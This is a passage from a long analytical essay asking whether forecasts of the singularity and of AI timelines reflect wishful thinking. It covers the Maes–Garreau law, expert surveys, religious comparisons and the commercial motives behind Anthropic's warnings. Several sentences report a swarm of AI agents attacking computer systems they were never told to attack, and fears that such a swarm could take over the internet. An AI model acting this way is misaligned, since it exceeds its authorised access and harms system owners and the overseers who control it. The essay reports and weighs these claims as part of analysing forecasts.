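One important exception is that an author chooses what evidence to show. Imagine a fund manager who runs 20 funds and sends his clients the results of only the five that beat the market. Every figure is correct, so a client could check them all without discovering the problem. Kurzweil's graphs raise a similar worry. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson complained that Kurzweil saw exponential growth everywhere, from transistor density to the number of mobile phones, and named transport and energy as areas where progress seemed to have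 slowed. Kurzweil's hopes give us a reason to look for the graphs he left out, but whether his forecast suffers depends on what those graphs show.

An absence of objections can mislead in the same way. Bostrom wrote that more than ten years after the engineer Eric Drexler published his calculations for molecular manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom, nobody had found a significant error in them. That is some evidence in Drexler's favour, but experts who think a proposal fanciful may never check it. Aaronson argued that a lack of counterarguments also means less the further ahead we look, since we may discover an unexpected reason why the goal was wrong.

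### The rapture of the nerds

Some critics argue instead that belief in the singularity has a religious origin, and call it the "rapture of the nerds". In some Christian teaching, the Rapture is a future event in which God lifts true believers up to heaven. Like the Rapture, the singularity is supposed to save people from suffering and death at a single decisive moment, which believers often expect within their own lifetimes. In technology forecasting, this expectation is called the Maes–Garreau law, and we can test it by comparing forecasters' predicted dates with their ages.

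*The Religion of Technology* (1997), by the historian David Noble, traces the Western enthusiasm for technology to a medieval Christian hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the faithful leave a corrupt world for a perfect one and receive better bodies. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker says that technology billionaires promise a form of salvation, and argues on scientific grounds that much of what they promise won't happen.

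The essayist Sam Kahn also accuses Elon Musk of salesmanship. Kahn first took Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as an economic forecast, then decided it was a vision of the end times from a man with products to sell. He compares Musk to a preacher who announces that the millennium is coming and asks for donations now. Kahn translates Kurzweil's promise that our mortality will be in our own hands as "we will be gods".

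If Noble is right, he has explained why engineers from a Christian culture find certain hopes attractive, but he hasn't shown whether a drug will slow ageing. Chemistry took over equipment and techniques from alchemy, and nobody doubts the periodic table for that reason. The philosopher Russell Blackford, an outspoken atheist, concedes in Metanexus' *Trite Truths About Technology*, a reply to the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, that the age of a religious idea doesn't discredit it.

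A prediction's resemblance to religion can also stay the same while the evidence for it changes. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, written around 2014, called the singularity "the rapture for nerds" and a form of faith. To show that the faith had no basis, it quoted the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that AI was not heading towards general intelligence and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That was a reasonable description of Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It doesn't describe the AI models of 2026, which can work on many kinds of task and help to build their own successors. The singularity resembles the Rapture as much as it did in 2014, so the resemblance can't have been a measure of how good the evidence was.

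A critic can make the comparison a better argument by basing it on track record. People have announced the end of the world as we know it many times, always wrongly, so we should give the next announcement a low probability. Hans Elde, a young transhumanist, took this argument seriously on 21 May 2011, the day the American preacher Harold Camping had said the Rapture would come. In Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* (2011), he asked how different Camping was from someone who insists that heaven on earth is inevitable and coming soon. Elde still agreed that technology would transform people, but he objected to how certain Kurzweil and others sounded when they announced what would happen and when.

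Whether Camping's failure counts against Kurzweil depends on how similar their predictions are. Bostrom accepts in his FAQ that transhumanism may serve some of the functions of religion, such as giving people a sense of direction and purpose. But he says transhumanists rely on science and engineering instead of "supernatural powers or divine intervention". Blackford adds that nobody has ever observed a supernatural being transforming the world, while people have watched technology transform societies for three or four centuries. Failed religious prophecies are therefore good evidence about divine intervention but weak evidence about medicine. Earlier predictions that science would soon remake humanity are a more relevant comparison.

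Relying on natural means is a low standard, however. Aaronson granted that the "Rapture of the Nerds" is compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survive long enough, but he doubted that it would happen before 2300. Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, applies a similar standard in Metanexus' *True Transhumanism*. The philosopher Don Ihde had called hype about technology a code for magic, and More replies that a technology can fairly be called magical thinking only if it is physically impossible. But someone can predict a physically possible result without any idea of how it would come about. More partly concedes this when he says that some believers in the singularity may be prone to "a kind of magical thinking", because they expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost instantly.

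Popular Science makes its best criticism of the same weakness when it points out that science-fiction writers tend not to explain how a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, a forgotten fragment of a government security program slowly grows into a mind, and Vinge explains this in a few paragraphs at the end. In *The Terminator*, the military computer simply "got smart". A forecaster who skips the same step deserves criticism, and that criticism is equally strong whether or not the forecast resembles a religious promise of eternal life.

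### What happens when a prophecy fails

People who compare these predictions to religion often add that a failed date will only make believers more fervent. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither arrived, the group decided that its own goodness had called off the flood, and members who had avoided publicity began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger made the case a leading example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict.

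Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He found that the group had sought converts well before the predicted flood. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

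Kelly says that later researchers mostly failed to find the same effect. Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and saw neither lasting conviction nor a drive for converts, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. He suspects survivorship bias in the evidence that such groups usually survive, because collapsed groups are harder to find and study. He reports that of five groups counted as survivors in an influential 1985 review, two fell apart immediately and one lost many members.

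*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report in The Debrief which noted that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older findings. But Martin's followers can no longer serve as simple proof that believers cling harder to a failed prophecy. They would be a poor guide to Kurzweil's followers anyway, because his best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, haven't arrived. Even if some of Kurzweil's followers became more fervent after 2045 passed without a singularity, their fervor wouldn't help us judge whether it might come in 2060.

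### Whether the doubters are wishful too

Transhumanists have often attributed other people's disbelief to wishful thinking. In the 1998 list discussion, one member agreed that people who dislike the idea of big change tell themselves it isn't likely. Hanson asked in reply whether transhumanists must then admit that "our beliefs about big change are likely wishful thinking as well". If the explanation covers most people, transhumanists need a reason to exempt themselves, and Hanson could not simply assume they had one.

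Bostrom's FAQ accuses the other side of "deathism", its name for comforting philosophies in which dying of old age is a fine thing. It says that developing such philosophies made some sense for most of history, when nobody could do anything about ageing. The FAQ argues that these beliefs were once fairly harmless but are now dangerous, because they encourage people to be passive when they could be taking steps to stay alive. It also suggests that there may be some hypocrisy among death's defenders, since a good many would probably choose to stay young among their friends rather than grow sick and die.

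This is also a debunking argument, and it has the same limits. That people find it comforting to accept death doesn't show that they are wrong to accept it. The FAQ also argues mainly against a view about value, that death is not so bad, and the hypothetical choice shows only what people want, while the dispute over Kurzweil's dates is about what will happen. Someone can hate death and still think medicine won't defeat it this century, or think a natural lifespan is best and still expect medicine to extend it.

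Acceptance of death could still influence a forecast. A man of 70 who has spent years making peace with dying may not welcome news of a one-in-five chance of living another century, since he would have to start hoping again and would probably be disappointed. But a person who truly doesn't mind dying has little at stake, so his attitude should barely distort his estimate. The FAQ's charge applies best to people who say they accept death but secretly don't.

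Aaronson doesn't fit either side's account. He described how his emotions affected his scepticism. Where Kurzweil saw a steady march of progress, he saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. Yet he shared Kurzweil's wish, and said he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to rid the world of loneliness, disease and death. Doubts deserve some extra weight when they come from someone who wants the outcome, for the same reason that an eager forecaster tells us most when he declines to say "soon".

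Aaronson's candour didn't make him a good forecaster of AI, though. He wrote that, if forced to guess at gunpoint, he would say human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". That now looks much too long, given forecasts such as Hassabis's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the weak point in a comment under Aaronson's post. He said that not knowing how to build an AI makes the problem feel very hard, and that people mistake this feeling for knowledge that the solution is far away. When powered flight was five years off, it still looked fifty years off or impossible. People can make this mistake without wishing for any particular outcome, and an honest list of Aaronson's emotions would not have revealed it.

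Motives on both sides don't make the two predictions equally likely. Suppose the listener who began at 10% hears an eager believer and an equally eager doubter, and decides to ignore them both. Her estimate is still 10%, which is much closer to the doubter's view than to Kurzweil's. Raising it takes evidence about ageing or AI, and a doubter who wants to lower it to 1% can't do so by pointing out how much Kurzweil fears death.

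### People who predict what they fear

Some forecasters expect a drastic change and dread it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that more intelligent machines could take control from people. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that the industry was gambling with people's lives. It also reports that a head of safety at Anthropic put the probability that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%.

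People who predict a catastrophe can't be engaging in simple wishful thinking about that outcome. Caplin and Leahy's model and the experiments with shocks both suggest that dread makes people underestimate a danger, so a forecaster who expects a catastrophe is going against that tendency. Suppose he is so reluctant to believe in the danger that he would announce it with probability 0.5 if it were real and 0.05 if it weren't. His announcement would raise a listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 53%.

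Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a harder case because he has both hopes and fears about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because a swarm of agents from the rival company OpenAI had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. But he also thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

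A man with those experiences has strong reasons to want medical progress quickly, so asking for a slowdown goes against one of his hopes. But his hope and his fear both depend on AI soon becoming extremely powerful. If a longing for cures led him to expect this, his fear might have followed from that belief. To rule this out, we would need to find people who expect powerful AI and never hoped for anything from it.

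The experiments give little support to the idea that fear also makes people predict disaster, since the more anxious participants showed more wishful thinking. But the participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, whereas Amodei believes that warnings can affect what happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Someone who thinks this has good reason to act like a smoke alarm, which is useful even if most of its alarms are false. Such a warning can be sensible when the probability of disaster is only 5%, so it doesn't imply that disaster is likely. The Anthropic safety lead's figure of "more than 10%" is more helpful because it is a probability, and someone who gives that figure may still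 think that humanity will probably survive.

Self-importance would explain hopeful and fearful predictions equally well. If AI is the most important event ever, the people who build it are among the most important people in history, whether it goes well or badly. Amodei's language can sound self-important. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in a January essay he described a "rite of passage" that will "test who we are as a species". In the same essay he complained that earlier warnings about AI had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", so he evidently knows the danger of writing this way. The motive is hard to test because it fits almost any dramatic forecast. It fits Coxon less well than most, since he gave up his place in the company, though a public resignation also brings attention.

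### The commercial explanation

The most detailed argument about Amodei concerns commercial interest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw his September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt the testing it already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing.

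Karpf's version is more plausible than the claim that Amodei invented the danger, because self-interest can easily shape what a sincere person recommends. It also doesn't count against the forecast, because Amodei could be right that a swarm of agents might soon do enormous damage but wrong about which rules would prevent it.

In September, Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the essay also carried a commercial risk, since it might lead the banks handling the listing to lower their valuation or postpone the sale. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using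 it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by the software blogger Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the documents it filed before the listing, and it had kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

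The share price is weak evidence of why Amodei wrote the essay. It closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. But Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Even if the essay had caused the rise, that would show only that Amodei benefited, not why he wrote it.

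All these arguments are about one number in the testimony calculation, the probability that Amodei would give the warning if it were false. If the warning would help his company whether or not it was true, that probability might be 0.4 instead of 0.05, and a listener who initially gave the warning a 10% chance of being true should raise that to about 12% instead of 53%. So a listener who suspects a strong commercial motive can reasonably give little weight to Amodei's word alone.

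She can then look for people who say similar things without the same interest. One is Lifland (2026), who wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who don't sell AI models. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take a slowdown of many years, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Forecasters have reputations to protect, and the group may have influenced Amodei or learned from the same people, so Lifland's view isn't fully independent. But Anthropic's share price doesn't explain it. He and Amodei also agree only about machine intelligence and its dangers, so their agreement doesn't support any date for ending ageing or uploading a mind.

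The listener can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, whatever he stood to gain by making it. However, METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR is "not meaningfully independent" of the company. If Gyges is right, Anthropic's motives matter again, because a company that controls access to the data can influence which evidence outsiders see.

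## Whether predicted dates follow the predictor's own lifetime

IEEE Spectrum complained that the forecasters had chosen dates conveniently close. If forecasters choose dates because they wish to escape death, their dates should depend on how long they have left to live. A 70-year-old would need death to become avoidable within about ten years, while a 30-year-old could wait fifty. Both have the same evidence about AI or ageing, so if they follow it, their ages should make little difference to the dates they predict.

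Comparing forecasters' published dates with their ages is the most direct test of the wish hypothesis so far, because it doesn't require guessing at what they feel. But ages can't be assigned at random, so a link between age and predicted date could instead reflect what forecasters learned by training in different decades.

### Maes's list and Kevin Kelly's law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified everyone she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, including some of her colleagues. She compared each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked with her, the two years matched in every case, meaning that each person expected the technology to arrive just in time for them to use it.

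Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine Wired, turned the observation into a law in 2007. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, who wrote *Radical Evolution*. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before the Maes–Garreau point, the latest date at which a prediction could come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's evidence was anecdotal.

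People who cite the law may mean any of three things:

- Most predicted dates fall before the predictor's death.
- Predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's death.
- Older people give earlier dates than younger people do, because they have less time left.

Predicted dates can match the predictors' lifetimes without any wishful thinking. A group of 30-year-olds who all say "in twenty years" will probably live to see their date, while the dates of 60-year-olds who say the same will cluster around the end of their lives. Maes's result could have come about this way. If everyone on her list was about 45 and guessed about 25 years, every date would have roughly matched a seventieth birthday. A difference between old and young predictors in how many years away they place the date is harder to produce by accident, so it is the best sign that people are fitting the date to their own lives.

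### Comparing the dates with life expectancy

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a much larger set of predictions about human-level AI rather than uploading. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

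Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so zero meant AI would arrive the year the predictor was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false in their data.

Whether 22% is low depends on what we would expect by chance. Suppose the 55 dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the predictor's death to thirty years after it, the range Armstrong and Sotala plotted. Ten of those sixty years are within five years of death, so about 17% of the dates, or nine, would fall there. The actual number, twelve, is slightly higher, but chance alone would produce at least twelve about one time in five. If the dates were spread over more than sixty years, fewer than nine would fall there by chance,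 and twelve would be more surprising. The result rules out a strong law, in which most people expect AI at the end of their lives, but not a mild tendency.

Armstrong and Sotala's test was also stricter than Kevin Kelly's law, which requires only that most predicted dates fall before the predictor's death. Someone who expects AI thirty years before he dies fits Kelly's law but fails the test. He would pass if he expected AI three years after his death, even though that would be too late to save him.

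Sotala also tested Kevin Kelly's version more directly. He assumed that people live to 80, and used 65 predictions from people whose ages he knew or who would obviously be dead by the date they gave. Of those dates, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 (41%) fell within the predictor's lifetime. So it isn't true that most people who predict human-level AI expect to see it.

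Sotala also listed, for 37 people, the gap between the predicted date and the predictor's expected death. The dates ranged from 41 years before that death to 184 years after it, and looked fairly evenly distributed to him. Nine fell in the last ten years of the predictor's expected life, and five fell in the ten years after. This small difference fits the law, but the numbers are too low to support much of a conclusion.

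AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared old and young predictors. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the researchers removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some other entries, and added a few that were missing, which left 65 predictions. The correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years until AI was −0.017. If everyone had predicted AI for the year they turned eighty, the correlation would have been −1, because each extra year of age would have shortened the wait by a year. The actual correlation was close to zero, so old and young people expected to wait about equally long.

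With only 65 predictions, the true correlation could still be as strong as about −0.25. A few predicted dates centuries away can also hide a pattern among the rest, and AI Impacts warns that extreme values strongly affect its averages. But the data are far from the perfect match Brooks described.

Sotala found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. We should expect this even if age has no influence on the predicted date, so it doesn't support the law. When a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old both say "in twenty years", only the 30-year-old is likely to be alive to see it. If they were fitting the date to their lives, the 75-year-old would have chosen an earlier one.

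These tests are seriously limited because they used predictions about human-level AI, while Maes asked about uploading, in which the predictor has a much greater personal stake. A person who dies a year before uploading becomes possible has missed it, unless someone has preserved the brain. Human-level AI may matter to the same person mainly as a scientific achievement or a threat. Kevin Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala did not separate predictors who looked forward to AI from those who dreaded it or didn't mind. If only a third of the 55 wanted AI to save them, the others could have hidden a real effect. Nobody seems to have repeated Maes's comparison on a large set of dates for uploading or the end of ageing.

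Kurzweil's predictions partly fit the law. He is 78, so on Sotala's assumption he would die in about 2028. His dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2032 for longevity escape velocity are within five years of that, so they would count as successes in Armstrong and Sotala's test, but his 2045 date for the singularity would not. The 2032 date probably matters most to him, because he would be 97 in 2045 and will probably need the medical advances to live that long. He published a version of the 2029 date in 1999, when he was about 51, and has kept it since. This fits the law, since his expected year of death has hardly changed, but he would also have kept the date if he saw no new reason to change it. In the illustration above, about one date in six would pass the test by luck, so one person's dates can't show whether the law holds.

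### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, that people always expect AI in 15 to 25 years. A researcher who predicts this gets credit for working on something that will soon be important, and nobody can prove him wrong during his current career. This explanation also questions predictors' motives, but the suspected motive is reputation rather than survival. Because it doesn't require older people to give earlier dates, it fits the near-zero correlation with age better than the Maes–Garreau law does.

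In the database, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence for the pattern. They were more troubled that the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, which suggested that experts and non-experts were guessing in similar ways. But "always" is an exaggeration, since nearly two-thirds of all predictions fell outside the range and gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common.

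Someone can also keep saying "in about twenty years" for a good reason. Suppose a woman thinks that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. In 1990 she would say that AI will more likely than not arrive within about 23 years. If nothing she learned by 2010 changed her 3% estimate, she would say 23 years again. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable estimates stay the same as time passes. AI Impacts found little evidence that people choose a fixed number of years to protect themselves.

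By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed, and their waiting times looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer predictions might well contain the same errors, which gave them another reason to distrust those predictions.

AI Impacts objected to this inference because a prediction can't count as failed until its date has passed, so the failed group favors short waiting times. Suppose that in 1985 ten people said AI was 10 years away, ten said 20 years and ten said 50, and that thirty more people gave the same mix of answers in 2010. By 2012 only the 10-year and 20-year predictions from 1985 could have failed. None of the failures would say 50 years, but a third of the whole set would, even though people had not changed how they made predictions. So if the failures do look like the whole set, the newer predictors must have given fewer long waiting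 times than the older ones did. The resemblance then suggests that predictions have changed, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

There is still some reason to doubt the newer predictions. AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them fairly similar. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If earlier predictors used bad methods and later ones gave much the same answers, that counts somewhat against the later predictions.

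The six oldest predictions, from before 1980, were all for AI within 30 years. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest. But in an early survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie, the median answer was 50 years, although the survey offered no options between 20 and 50. The early optimism may have been more common among people who made public statements than among AI researchers in general.

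### Who makes the predictions

AI Impacts found a similar difference in later predictions. Surveys tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, although around half of the surveys it compared showed no clear difference. Someone who expects AI in 2300 has little reason to announce it, and few journalists would be interested. Maes could list only people who had predicted uploading in public, so she would have missed people with similarly distant dates. Her list would have contained mostly dates soon enough to be worth announcing, even if hope had no effect on what anyone believed.

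People also choose their careers partly based on what they expect. Among predictions made since 2000 in AI Impacts' version of the data, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. About 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher (Grace 2015, *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*). The groups were small, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 others.

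This could happen without any wishful thinking. In a hypothetical group of 90 students who have read the same papers and reason equally well, estimates differ because the question is hard. Thirty think human-level AI is 15 years away, thirty think it is 40 years away, and thirty think it is 100 years away. All of the 15-year group and ten of the 40-year group go to work on AGI, while the rest choose work they consider more useful. The median student expects human-level AI in 40 years, but the median AGI researcher expects it in 15. A journalist who asks only the researchers would hear a much earlier date than the whole group would have given.

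AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect makes expert predictions too early by decades, because most published predictions come from people in the field. But Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gave two other explanations for why AGI researchers predict earlier dates than others do. They might underestimate how long their own project will take, as people often do, or their work might teach them something that others don't know. We should give their predictions more weight if they know more, and less if selection explains the difference. Grace found that the patterns these explanations would produce are too similar to tell apart. AI Impacts also lists wishful thinking as a possible explanation, and these data can't distinguish it from the others.

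Eleven years later, the expertise explanation looks stronger. If Hassabis is right to expect AGI in 2028 or 2029, even the AGI researchers' median of 2033 was too late. But Hassabis runs an AI laboratory, so he belongs to the same selected group. Predictions from people who didn't go into AI would be better evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes predictions from superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually well on many subjects. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. If experts gave early dates mainly because optimists go into AI, their dates should have been the earliest. But the question was much narrower than human-level AI, and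 those who agree to answer questions about AI may not be typical of superforecasters.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The company researchers may have joined because they already expected such growth, their employers' interests may influence them, or they may have better information. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view.

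### Surveys in which the wait has shrunk

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. These surveys don't rely on people who volunteer predictions, but they can't correct for who becomes an AI researcher in the first place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cites AI Impacts for the warning that expert surveys may include too many optimists.

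The main survey question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,778 researchers' answers to the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

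| Year of survey | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers always expected to wait the same number of years, the 2061 date should have moved to 2069 by 2024. Instead it moved to 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about twenty in eight years. The last two surveys both put AI about twenty years away, so a critic who saw only those could miss the change. The change doesn't fit the Maes–Garreau law either. Researchers who dated AI to the end of their own lives would have had no reason to move the date 19 years earlier, since their life expectancy didn't fall by nearly that much.

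In October 2026 the publication Cybernews ran a much smaller poll, asking 103 AI researchers about AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. About half of the researchers thought that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

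A shorter predicted wait doesn't show that researchers have become better forecasters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date they predicted for machines outperforming people at everything moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their dates couldn't have moved 13 years earlier. Even so, researchers can't have based the general date only on their expectations for each task. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the surveys, were real evidence of progress, but excitement about them may also have affected the answers.

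The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. In the 2024 survey, the date for every occupation was 2098. Grace and colleagues also asked half of the researchers to name the year in which AI would reach a given probability, and the other half to give the probability for a given year. The wait for machines that could do every task was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Adamczewski adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the combined dates depend on how analysts turn each person's answers into a curve and how they merge the curves.

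A change of wording can move the predicted date by nearly seventy years, from 2047 to 2116, so a wish that moved it by five would be hard to detect. It also seems unlikely that researchers hold a fixed date chosen so that the event comes in time to save their own lives. Many of them could hope to be alive in 2047 but hardly any in 2116, and a strong need to see the event should have made both dates earlier.

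The surveys may also have missed people with different views. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. About 15% responded to the 2023 survey, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the invitation. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most of the groups they checked responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely, but people in the same group can still differ in how interested they are in AI's future.

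None of this properly tests whether predictions vary with age. The 2022 survey recorded how long researchers had worked in their area but not how old they were. Experience had almost no relationship with their predicted dates, and the more experienced researchers gave slightly later ones, the opposite of what the law predicts. Where researchers had studied made more difference in 2023, when those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than the others did. Differences in remaining lifespan seem unlikely to explain that gap.

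Some people who don't want AGI to arrive also expect it soon. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with AI safety and threats to human survival gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes even earlier dates, including one from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He wrote in November, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", and described himself as "scared, sad, and angry."

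Mother Jones reports that such warnings became much more urgent within a few weeks, and considers METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic the most influential new evidence. The predictors' life expectancies barely changed in those weeks, so they probably don't explain the new urgency. Selection may still have influenced the dates, because people who think AI is both close and dangerous are the most likely to work on its dangers. They also belong to a small community where many people know each other, so they may share mistakes. Kokotajlo's date is well within his own lifetime, but he would plainly prefer it to be later.

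## How past predictions of a transformed humanity turned out

Many predicted dates have now passed, so we can check whether the changes arrived on time. A wrong date alone isn't a sign of wishful thinking, because people with no hopes about the future also find it hard to predict. If a forecaster's dates are too late about as often as they are too early, the subject was probably just difficult. But if he wanted the changes and his dates are nearly always too early, he may be biased. The clearest sign of wishful thinking would be if his dates were furthest off for the changes he wanted most.

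Suppose a man who dreads going deaf predicts ten advances in hearing aids and ten in railways. If both arrive about five years later than he predicted, he is probably too optimistic about technology in general. If the railway advances arrive on time and the hearing aid advances are fifteen years late, his dread is a plausible explanation for the difference, although hearing aids may also be harder to improve than railways.

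Most scorecards record only whether a statement was true in a given year, so they don't count it as an error when a change comes earlier than predicted. Suppose someone predicts that computers will translate phone calls in 2009. If they already do so in 2003, the prediction is marked correct, even though it was six years too pessimistic. If they first do so in 2015, it is marked wrong. Nearly all the visible errors will therefore be changes that came late or never came, even if the forecaster has no bias.

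### Henry Adams and the coal curve

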